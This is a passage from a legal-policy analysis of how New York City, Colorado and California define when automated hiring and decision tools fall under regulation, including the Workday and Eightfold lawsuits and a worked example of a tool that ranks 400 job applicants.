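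The Council also excluded tools that neither "support" a decision nor materially affect people, such as spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. A program that supports a recruiter's decision without substantially assisting it is not covered, because it fails the definition, but it doesn't fit the exclusion either. An applicant could cite this gap as a sign that the Council meant "substantially assist" to be easy to satisfy.

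An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. The law places no duties on the vendor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an employer does not have to act on a bad audit result, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

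The required part of the audit is a simple calculation that compares sex and racial groups. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that moves forward, then divides it by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. In an example from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), 48% of men and 47% of women move forward, so the ratio for women is 0.979. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

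The median is a poor guide in the hiring example, where the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 400. Suppose half the applicants are women, and 100 men and 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00. But the top 50 could consist of 40 men and 10 women, which would give a ratio of 0.25 for the applications the recruiter reads.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 250 days of use could cost up to $374,000. Each missing notice is also a violation, so failing to notify 400 city residents on the first day could cost up to $200,000.

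### How the definition changed

DCWP published a first draft of its rules in September 2022, a second in December and the final version on 6 April 2023. The second draft drew 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' articles.

The hardest part was deciding what "substantially assist or replace" means. Under the final rule, an employer's use of a tool's output meets this description in three situations:

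1. The employer relies only on the output and considers no other factor.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The first draft was slightly broader, because the third situation included using the output to "overrule or modify" a conclusion. DCWP deleted "or modify" in the second draft, saying it wanted a more focused definition. For example, a recruiter might rate a candidate 7 out of 10, see a low score from the tool and lower the rating to 5. The recruiter has used the output to modify the conclusion, but has overruled it only if a 5 means rejection.

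Some businesses liked the narrow test. DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) records that the payroll company ADP had praised the first draft for limiting the law to tools that are the primary factor in a decision. BSA, which later objected to the EU's draft guidelines, welcomed the deletion of "or modify". The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to narrow the test further by keeping only the first situation. It also asked the city to exempt software that searches résumés for qualifications.

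Most of the other commenters on the definition thought it was far too narrow. The research institute Data & Society argued that the definition covered tools that replace a decision but not those that assist one, although the Council had included both. It also pointed out that the second situation would have odd results. A score that counts for 49% of a decision is not covered if one other factor counts for 51%, but a score that counts for 20% is covered if eight other factors count for 10% each. The New York Civil Liberties Union added that an employer could give two tools equal weight and not have to audit either.

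BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, reported that employers very rarely use a tool in any of the three ways. It had a commercial interest in a broader law, but Data & Society, which did not sell audits, made much the same prediction. The software company Credo AI raised the more practical problem that very few organisations measure how much weight they give a tool's output.

DCWP kept all three situations unchanged from the second draft, so neither the Chamber nor the critics got what they wanted. The critics had the better reading of the statute, because a factor can substantially assist a decision without being the most important one. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, suggested covering any "important or significant factor" instead, which would have been closer to what the Council passed but no easier to apply. DCWP's version looks more precise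 because it compares the weights of factors, but most employers don't assign weights.

The critics had more success with the definition of AI. The second draft covered only techniques that met three conditions: they make a prediction or classification, a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance, and someone refines the model through cross-validation or with training and test data. BABL AI and the non-profit ForHumanity wanted DCWP to drop the definition altogether. ForHumanity reported that vendors were already using the wording to avoid the law. Data & Society objected mainly to the second condition, because people usually choose the inputs for a tool that reads résumés. DCWP broadened the definition by removing the third condition, but it kept the second and so did not resolve the objection about inputs.

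The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked for clear standards for audits and auditors but did not comment on which tools the law should cover. DCWP clarified the audit calculations and tightened the rules on auditors' independence, but it set no professional standards and keeps no list of approved auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, points out that auditors still decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

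Several narrower requests had mixed results.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the number of applicants behind each scoring rate | BABL AI | Accepted |
| Say whether auditors may leave out very small groups | Sapia.ai, a hiring-software company | They may, below 2% of the data |
| Test for bias at higher cut-offs than the median | Credo AI | No change |
| Let a company's own staff perform the audit | ADP and BSA | No change |
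| Wait at least 180 days before enforcing the rules | ADP | Enforcement began after 90 days |
| Exempt healthcare employers | NYU Langone Health, a hospital group | No change |

In a comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) page, NYU Langone reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, which shows why employers want these tools. The group objected to waiting ten business days after giving notice before using a tool. DCWP later made compliance easier by explaining that an employer can post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, start using the tool for any job.

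CDT also wanted the law to cover targeted job advertising and recruiting, since people who never hear about a job cannot apply for it, but DCWP limited the law to people who have already applied for a specific position. An employer can therefore use an unaudited tool to choose 50 people from a database and invite them to apply, but needs an audit to use the same tool to choose 50 people from a pile of applications.

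### The hiring tool under the city's rule

The tool that scores 400 applicants is probably covered if the job is at an office in New York City. It learned its scoring from past hires, so a computer at least partly determined which factors matter. It screens applicants, and DCWP's answers confirm that the law applies at every stage of hiring. Nobody opens the 350 lowest-scoring applications, so the employer rejects them on the score alone, which is the first situation in the rule.

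But the employer could avoid the law with a small change, by having the software show the recruiter all 400 names in order of score, next to each person's degree and years of experience. If the recruiter starts at the top and stops after 50, the same 350 people may get no interview, but the employer can describe the score as one of several factors. To disprove that description, DCWP would need the recruiter's testimony or records of which files the recruiter opened.

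The employer could also openly set the weights so that the tool's score counts for 30% of a total, and education and experience count for 35% each. The tool would then be outside the law, even though its score could still decide who ranks 50th and who ranks 51st.

New York City's law does not cover hiring software that only adds up points from a table someone typed in, because a person chose both the inputs and their weights. Software that uses logistic regression is more likely to be covered, because the computer calculates the weights and the City Council named "statistical modeling" in the law. The employer's best reply is that a person still chose the inputs. Coverage is less likely in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines exclude logistic regression from the definition of AI.

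### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job-seeker would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

The study could not show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may use one but have decided that the output doesn't outweigh every other factor, or may use a covered tool and ignore the law. The study calls the absence of a posted audit "null compliance" because it doesn't show whether the employer is complying.

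The problem comes from the definition more than from the study's method. If the law covered every tool that scores applicants, as Data & Society proposed, an investigator would only have to show that an employer used such a tool and had not published an audit. Under DCWP's test, the investigator also has to find out how recruiters weighed the score, which is information held inside the company. Data & Society had predicted the low numbers, and Jacob Metcalf, who signed its comments, was one of the study's authors. But the numbers would look the same if most employers were ignoring the law.

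The published audits are not a representative sample. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer that gets a bad result has a good reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool, and if it decides that the law doesn't, it never publishes the result.

The EU partly solves this problem by requiring a provider that claims the exemption for minor tasks to register the system and give its reasons. New York employers do not have to register or publish a decision that their tool is outside the law. BSA had asked whether a company would need to keep evidence that its users don't rely solely on a score, and said it understood the answer to be no because the rules didn't mention it. DCWP did not add such a requirement to the final rule. A short public statement from each employer that uses a hiring tool would at least show where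 the disputes are, though it would not settle whether the employer was right.

### The state audit and the city's response

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

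DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the auditors made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would probably receive few complaints, because applicants who receive no notice usually do not know that the employer used a tool.

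DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and how companies published the results. One company may have had several of these potential violations, but the difference is still large. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

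The comparison measures how well DCWP checks audits, but it provides almost no evidence about disputes over scope. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so they had all acted as if the law applied to them. This left out the employers that matter most for scope, those that had published nothing.

The Comptroller recommended looking for those employers, for example through federal discrimination cases, but DCWP declined. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why there were so few complaints, or to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the law's design makes such evidence hard to find and DCWP was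 declining to look for it. DCWP did accept a recommendation to use more interviews and demonstrations of tools, which could show how recruiters actually use the scores.

The agency has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner after Mayor Zohran Mamdani's election. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

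These changes make it riskier for an employer to assume that nobody will check, but they do not clarify the definition. The proposed rules that WilmerHale lists concern junk fees and AI chatbots, not hiring tools.

### Mobley v. Workday: is a software vendor an agent?

Local Law 144 does not apply to vendors, but a federal court in California has allowed a rejected applicant to sue one directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications. He was rejected every time and sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

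The federal discrimination laws apply to employers, employers' agents and employment agencies, and do not mention software vendors. Workday was not going to employ Mobley, so the case depended on whether it was an agent or an employment agency. Workday argued that it was neither, because it only sold software and its customers set the criteria and made the decisions. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting Mobley.

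In July 2024, Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent. Employers have traditionally decided which applicants to reject and which to consider further. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had handed part of that job to Workday, whose software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying the employers' instructions. Lin cited a rejection that Mobley received at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying, as a sign that no person had been involved. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet or an email program, to which an employer does not delegate that responsibility.

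Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, although the EEOC had supported it. Under the statute, an employment agency procures workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had described software that screened people who had already applied rather than recruiting them. New York's law covers almost the reverse. A company that searches a database and invites people to apply looks like an employment agency under federal law, but DCWP does not count its search as screening. New York covers software that ranks applications, if it has enough weight in the decision, but such software does not make its vendor an employment agency under federal law.

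The reasoning about agents fits hiring software better than DCWP's test does because it depends on which task the employer has handed over, so a court does not need to work out whether a score counted for 49% or 51% of the decision. A court also has better ways to find the facts, since each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses. But litigation is slow and expensive, and it took 17 months just to establish that Mobley could sue Workday as the employers' agent.

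The ruling is also preliminary, and other trial judges do not have to follow it. Lin had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so Workday could still argue later that its customers make the choices. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. A vendor that acts as an agent is answerable for discrimination, but the applicant still has to prove that discrimination happened.

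In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, but Lin did not accept the group's size as a reason to refuse. Two months later she extended the group to people whose applications went through HiredScore, AI software that Workday had bought. These preliminary decisions established who could receive notice of the case and join it, but not whether the tools discriminated.

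The vendor in the hiring example is in a somewhat better position than Workday. Its tool scores applicants but rejects nobody, and the employer chose to stop reading at 50. The vendor could argue that the employer kept the job of rejecting people. But the vendor knows that employers buy a ranking to avoid reading every application, and Lin's reasoning covered software that recommends candidates as well as software that rejects them.

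### Eightfold: is an applicant score a consumer report?

In January 2026, two job-seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in a California state court. They argued that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets Americans see and correct their credit records. They also brought similar claims under California law, but did not accuse the company of discrimination.

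According to the complaint, Eightfold gathers information about applicants from beyond their applications, compares them with data on more than a billion workers, and scores each from 0 to 5 on how well they match the job. Employers then allegedly discard people with low scores, who never learn their scores. Eightfold denies this account of its data, saying that it uses only what candidates share or its customers provide and does not scrape social media.

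The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers more than credit. A consumer report can be any communication about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that a consumer reporting agency supplies for use in deciding whether to employ them. The information only has to serve as "a factor" in the decision, so a score that counted for 10% of the decision would qualify. New York's threshold is much higher, and Colorado and California have set others in their own AI rules.

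The argument is therefore mostly about who produces the score. A consumer reporting agency regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The job-seekers can argue that Eightfold does this, and Eightfold can reply that it supplies a tool and the employer does the evaluating.

That reply has a strong precedent. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple had trouble refinancing their home after software made by the mortgage company Fannie Mae wrongly indicated a past foreclosure. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. It reasoned that when lenders use software to evaluate a borrower, the lenders are doing the evaluating, not the software's maker. This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Workday ruling, in which the software's maker could be responsible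 because employers had handed it part of the decision. But the two statutes are worded differently, so both rulings can stand.

Whether the precedent applies could depend on the disputed facts about Eightfold's data. If Eightfold adds its own information about an applicant, it is assembling information, which weakens the comparison with Fannie Mae's software. The comparison is much stronger if Eightfold analyses only the files an employer gives it. The precedent would not bind a California state court, although a state judge would probably take it seriously.

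In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, advised employers that algorithmic scores from outside companies can be consumer reports. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, after a change of government. The Act did not change, so the job-seekers can still make the same argument, but without the agency's support.

If they win, applicants would gain rights that Local Law 144 does not give them. An employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining a score, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could dispute errors, and they would not have to prove discrimination. A company that wilfully broke the rules could owe each person between $100 and $1,000, even without proof of financial loss. That would come to as much as $350,000 for the 350 people in the hiring example whose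 applications nobody read. But the vendor in that example would have a good defence, because its tool scores only what the applicants wrote.

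## Colorado and California: how much a tool must influence a decision

New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion. Colorado and California also regulate automated decisions about loans, homes, education and health care, and each had to decide how much a tool must affect a decision before the law applies. At first, both states' tests covered software that only helped a person decide. Both raised the threshold after businesses objected, California much further than Colorado. Companies must comply with both sets of rules from 1 January 2027.

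### Colorado's 2024 Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI, on 17 May 2024. It regulated any "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected someone's access to education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or the terms on which they got them.

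The Act defined "substantial factor" loosely. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Suppose a loan officer reads a borrower's whole file and then glances at a risk score. The software would have counted as high-risk even if no score had ever changed the officer's mind, because the score assists the officer and could change the result. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a lower bar than the wording that later replaced it.

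The Act also excluded a list of technologies from the high-risk category, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, firewalls and spam filters, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The list therefore excluded very little, because a technology that did neither wasn't high-risk in the first place.

### Two years of pressure

When Polis signed the Act, he criticised its "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The Act would have required companies using high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year, and critics thought this would burden small firms most. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies warned the Act would drive businesses away from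 Colorado.

An attempt to rewrite the Act failed in the legislature in spring 2025. That summer, legislators postponed the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Braidwood (2026), the head of a compliance company, identifies the bill that did this as SB 25B-004. In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, which the governor had set up, drafted a complete replacement, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026).

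The federal government also pressed for change. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's Act by name and created a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the Act, and the federal government moved to join the case. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, this was the first time it had moved to join a suit against a state AI law.

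Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. Both chambers had passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the state was probably responding to the lawsuit and the federal opposition. That may be why the bill passed so quickly, but the lawsuit can't have prompted the new influence test, because the working group had proposed it a month before xAI sued.

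### What "materially influence" means

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the term "high-risk". It defines automated decision-making technology as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to produce output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The bill's duties apply only to covered technology, meaning technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

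An output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision. *De minimis* is lawyers' Latin for something too small to matter.
2. It affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending or narrowing the options.

The definition leaves out "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

The main change is from "capable of altering" the outcome to "affects" it. A lender could previously classify its software by looking at where the score appeared in the process, but now it has to know whether the score made a difference. The loan officer's software is outside the law if the officer would always have made the same decision without the score.

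The company must tell people about a covered tool before using it, when it cannot yet know whether the output will affect the outcome. A cautious company will notify everyone, while one confident that its staff decide independently may notify nobody. An applicant who gets no notice will find it hard to challenge that judgement.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new scope "significantly narrower", which is true of the influence test and even more true of the duties. Companies no longer have to assess the impact of their systems or take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They must give notice, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days, and offer correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, review by a person. But the new law covers more kinds of technology. The old Act covered only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, while the new one covers "computation",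 which includes a program that adds up points from a table somebody typed in.

### The new exclusions

The new list of excluded technologies repeats many old entries, mostly without the condition that had left those exclusions with no effect. The law excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning. People could still dispute whether this exclusion applies to a spreadsheet that runs a logistic regression, which some class as machine learning and others as ordinary statistics.

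The Act also excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A program that shortens each CV to three lines can therefore fall outside the law, even if it omits the licence that would have got a nurse an interview. The exclusion no longer applies if the program also labels the nurse a weak candidate.

Colorado excludes a chatbot only if its acceptable use policy prohibits using the generated content in consequential decisions and nobody has advertised, configured or intended the chatbot for such decisions. The exclusion refers to the intention of "a person", which could be the customer, whereas the EU's definition of intended purpose depends on the provider's intention. An employer that asks a general assistant to rank applicants therefore can't rely on the supplier's prohibition. The supplier has a separate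 defence, since its documentation duties apply only if someone marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the product for such decisions.

The Act also excludes some activities entirely, including advertising, fraud prevention and checks for money laundering. A bank whose software wrongly flags a customer as a fraudster owes that customer no explanation under the Act.

### Two readings of "de minimis"

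The legislature left much of the remaining work to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose office must write rules on disclosures and consumer rights. The office may also clarify "materially influence", including through presumptions and examples, and many commenters asked it to.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of *de minimis* for comment in August 2026. Under the triviality standard, a factor is *de minimis* only if it has a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome, and it does not become *de minimis* just because other factors weighed more. Under the substantial-factor standard, a factor is *de minimis* if it is not substantial, as may happen when independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

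Suppose a landlord bases 20% of a decision on a tool's score and 80% on references and payslips that an employee has read. The triviality standard covers the tool, because 20% is not trivial, but the landlord has a good argument that the substantial-factor standard does not cover it.

The substantial-factor standard in the draft rules reuses a phrase from the repealed Act, with nearly the opposite effect. The 2024 Act used "substantial factor" to cover any output that could change a decision, whereas the draft rules use it to exclude tools that do change some decisions, if other information matters much more.

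The triviality standard fits the statute better. "De minimis" ordinarily means negligible, and few people would call a fifth of a decision negligible. One argument for the other reading is that the Act separately excludes "trivial" uses, so "de minimis" would add nothing if it meant the same. But legislatures often include redundant terms to be safe, and if this one had wanted to require a substantial factor, it could have kept the words it was repealing.

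Businesses had asked for a higher threshold. In July, the technology trade group CCIA (2026) told the attorney general's office that "non-de minimis" was far lower than California's test, under which a tool must replace human decision-making. The office adopted a substantial-factor standard in a revised draft on 6 October. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, this standard makes it easier for companies to argue that a tool is out of scope. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice in Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

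An example in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how uncertain this standard is. An employer tells a rejected candidate that it weighted a tool's score equally with the scores of the employees who interviewed them. The draft evidently treats this tool as covered. But if four employees interviewed the candidate, their scores make up 80% of the total, and the employer could say that those scores played a significantly larger role than the tool's.

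### Who has to prove influence

Both versions in the August notice presume that a score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced a decision if three things are true:

- It concerned the individual.
- The decision-maker saw it, or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
- The outcome was consistent with it.

Under the substantial-factor standard, the company can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information and that this information supported the outcome.

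This could matter more than the definition. In New York City, the regulator has to work out how recruiters weighed a score, using records that only the employer has. In Colorado, a company without records would lose the argument. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), advises employers to expect coverage of any tool that ranks or scores people.

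Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. If an experienced underwriter and an accurate tool both identify a borrower as unable to repay, their agreement means the lender must prove that the underwriter did not rely on the tool. The more accurate both are, the more often this will happen. The objection is correct, but the burden on the lender is modest, because the underwriter's notes on the borrower's income and debts would be good evidence of independent review.

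The presumption also leaves out some cases in which a tool influenced the decision. A property manager might plan to ask for a deposit of one month's rent, see that the tool recommends three, and settle on two. The recommendation led the manager to double the deposit, but the manager can say that the outcome was not consistent with it. The statute still covers this case, but the attorney general would have to prove the influence.

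Crenshaw also wanted the rules to confirm that software applying fixed criteria chosen by people is not covered, because it exercises no discretion. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which covers computation in general and makes a specific exception for simple spreadsheets. That exception would be unnecessary if the Act already excluded all software without machine learning.

Consumer groups criticized the draft as too lenient. At the hearing on 26 October, a lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups mostly wanted more time to comply and raised conflicts with existing laws.

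### When Colorado can enforce the law

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for the mandatory rules. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve more months. The attorney general's office said only that it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

The xAI case may give companies more time. In April, Weiser joined xAI in asking the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the result as a temporary restraining order dated 27 April. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until June to renew that request.

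*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. If the order is still in place in January, a company that violates the law that month could permanently escape a penalty for that violation, because the order's protection depends on when a violation occurs.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives individuals no right to sue. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated.

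### California: from assisting people to replacing them

In 2020, California's voters created a privacy agency and told it to regulate automated decision-making technology, but did not define the term. The agency's first draft, in November 2023, covered any system that used computation to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". By March 2024 the agency had narrowed "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate", and it kept that wording when it began formal rulemaking in November 2024.

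Under that draft, a tool substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a "key factor". The agency gave the example of a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor. This was a lower threshold than New York City's three-part test, because a score can be a key factor without outweighing every other factor.

The draft also explained when a spreadsheet would count. A business that used one to run a regression on its best managers' characteristics, and then promoted junior staff who shared them, was covered because the spreadsheet replaced a person's judgement. A manager who used one to add up colleagues' ratings was not covered, because people had made the evaluations.

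Businesses objected that the definition would cover ordinary software even where an employee made the decision, and wanted the rules limited to fully automated decisions. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for the state's privacy law, voted against starting the formal process because he thought the draft went too far. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency about the cost to California's technology industry.

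The agency published a narrower text in May 2025, and its board adopted the rules in July. The rules cover technology only if it "replaces" or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The agency's main explanation was that the change would make the rules simpler for businesses to implement.

Agency staff estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost businesses roughly $830 million in the first year under the earlier draft and $140 million under the revision. The new definition did not produce all of that saving, because the agency also dropped separate provisions on behavioural advertising and on training AI systems.

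### Human involvement

"Substantially replace" suggests that a tool could be covered even if a person plays a small part. The definition rules this out, since it applies only when a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Everything then depends on what counts as involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives three requirements for the reviewer:

- They must know how to interpret and use the output.
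- They must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- They must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A company can meet the requirements on knowledge and authority in advance, with a training course and a job description. Only the review requires work on every case, so most disputes will probably be about whether a reviewer analysed anything. A reviewer who confirms a score without opening the file should fail the review requirement, but it is harder to classify one who opens the file for ten seconds.

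Consumer and labour groups argued that the change would let companies avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. People tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, so a reviewer may formally meet all three requirements but almost never disagree with the tool. Workers would not hear about the tool either, because an employer that considers its reviewers sufficiently involved does not have to notify them. Business groups replied that a person who can change the decision is already the safeguard, and that a broader definition would produce notices about routine software that nobody would read.

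The critics' point about notice is the stronger one. The three requirements are reasonable, but the company decides privately whether it meets them, as employers do in New York City. Under Colorado's presumption, the company would at least have to produce its evidence when the attorney general challenges it.

California's test resembles the GDPR's "solely" requirement, but California has no equivalent of the CJEU's ruling that a score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. California's rules do not cover a lender that follows a score in 98 of 100 cases if its staff properly review each file.

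The Colorado attorney general's substantial-factor standard borrows much of California's test, including its references to the reviewer's knowledge, authority and review of other information. But in Colorado these facts help a company rebut a presumption, while in California they take the tool out of the definition.

California's civil rights regulator set a much lower threshold for employment. Its rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to any computational process that makes a decision about a job or "facilitates" a person's decision. The rules still apply if an employer has a recruiter review the scores, but they do not give applicants the notices or explanations that the privacy rules require.

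### The tests compared

The tests differ most when a person reviews every case. For example, a recruiter might read all 400 applications with the tool's scores in view and usually agree with them.

| Rule | Influence required | Is the tool covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 Act (repealed) | The output assists the decision and could alter it | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 Act, triviality standard (not chosen) | More than trivial, and it affects the outcome | Presumably yes, unless the recruiter can show independent judgement |
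| Colorado, 2026 Act, substantial-factor standard (October draft) | A substantial factor, and it affects the outcome | Presumably yes, but the careful reading is good evidence against it |
| California privacy rules, 2024 draft | A key factor in a person's decision | Yes, if the score was a key factor |
| California privacy rules, final | No human involvement | No |
| California civil rights rules | It facilitates a person's decision | Yes |
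| New York City | The only factor, the weightiest one, or one that overrules the others | Only if the score outweighed or overruled everything else |

### The hiring tool in both states

In the original example, the recruiter reads only the 50 applications with the highest scores. Colorado's law very probably covers the tool. It scores each applicant, the scores determine which files the recruiter sees, and the 350 applicants with low scores get no interview, so the presumption applies. The employer cannot show that anyone independently reviewed those 350 files.

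It might argue that it applied a fixed cut-off, which is grounds for rebuttal under the October draft, according to Crenshaw. But the August notice's example was a minimum grade average, which tests a fact about the applicant. A cut-off based on the tool's own score lets the tool influence the decision, and that influence is what the law covers.

The employer must therefore send 350 people an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If each missing explanation is a separate violation, sending none could cost the employer up to $7 million. Rejected applicants can also ask for a person to reconsider them. If all 350 asked and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 29 hours. The employer might argue that this was not commercially reasonable.

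California's privacy rules apply only if the employer is large enough, for instance with annual revenue above about $28 million. If it is, the rules cover the tool's use on the 350 applicants whose files nobody reads, because no person was involved in rejecting them. The recruiter's reading of the other 50 files probably counts as human involvement, which would put the tool outside the definition for those applicants.

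The employer has to tell applicants about the tool in advance and explain its output on request. It normally also has to let them opt out or appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan points out an exception for tools that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A vendor that can show its tool meets those two conditions saves its customers from having to offer an opt-out or appeal, which is the most expensive of these duties.

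Giving the tool's score a low weight in a total could avoid New York City's law, but it would not avoid Colorado's or California's. A computer still produces the total, the total is an output that ranks people, and nobody reads the lowest-ranked files.

The EU's AI Act and New York City's law don't cover the crude version of the tool, which adds points from a typed-in table, but the rules in Colorado and California do because they cover computation of any kind. A Colorado employer could move the table into a spreadsheet and claim the exclusion for spreadsheets. That exclusion applies only to spreadsheets that "require human analysis", so the employer would have to explain what analysis the 350 unread applications received.

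## Medical software and the intended-use test

Nobody yet knows how the influence tests in Colorado and California will work in practice, but American medical device law has applied a similar test to software since 2016. The law excludes some programs that advise doctors, provided that a doctor can check the advice and does not have to rely mainly on it. The regulator has since changed its view of which programs qualify for this exclusion, though Congress has not amended the test.

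### How intended use makes software a device

In both the United States and the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that analyses images of the retina is a medical device if the maker sells it to detect eye disease, but not if the maker sells it to control who enters a building.

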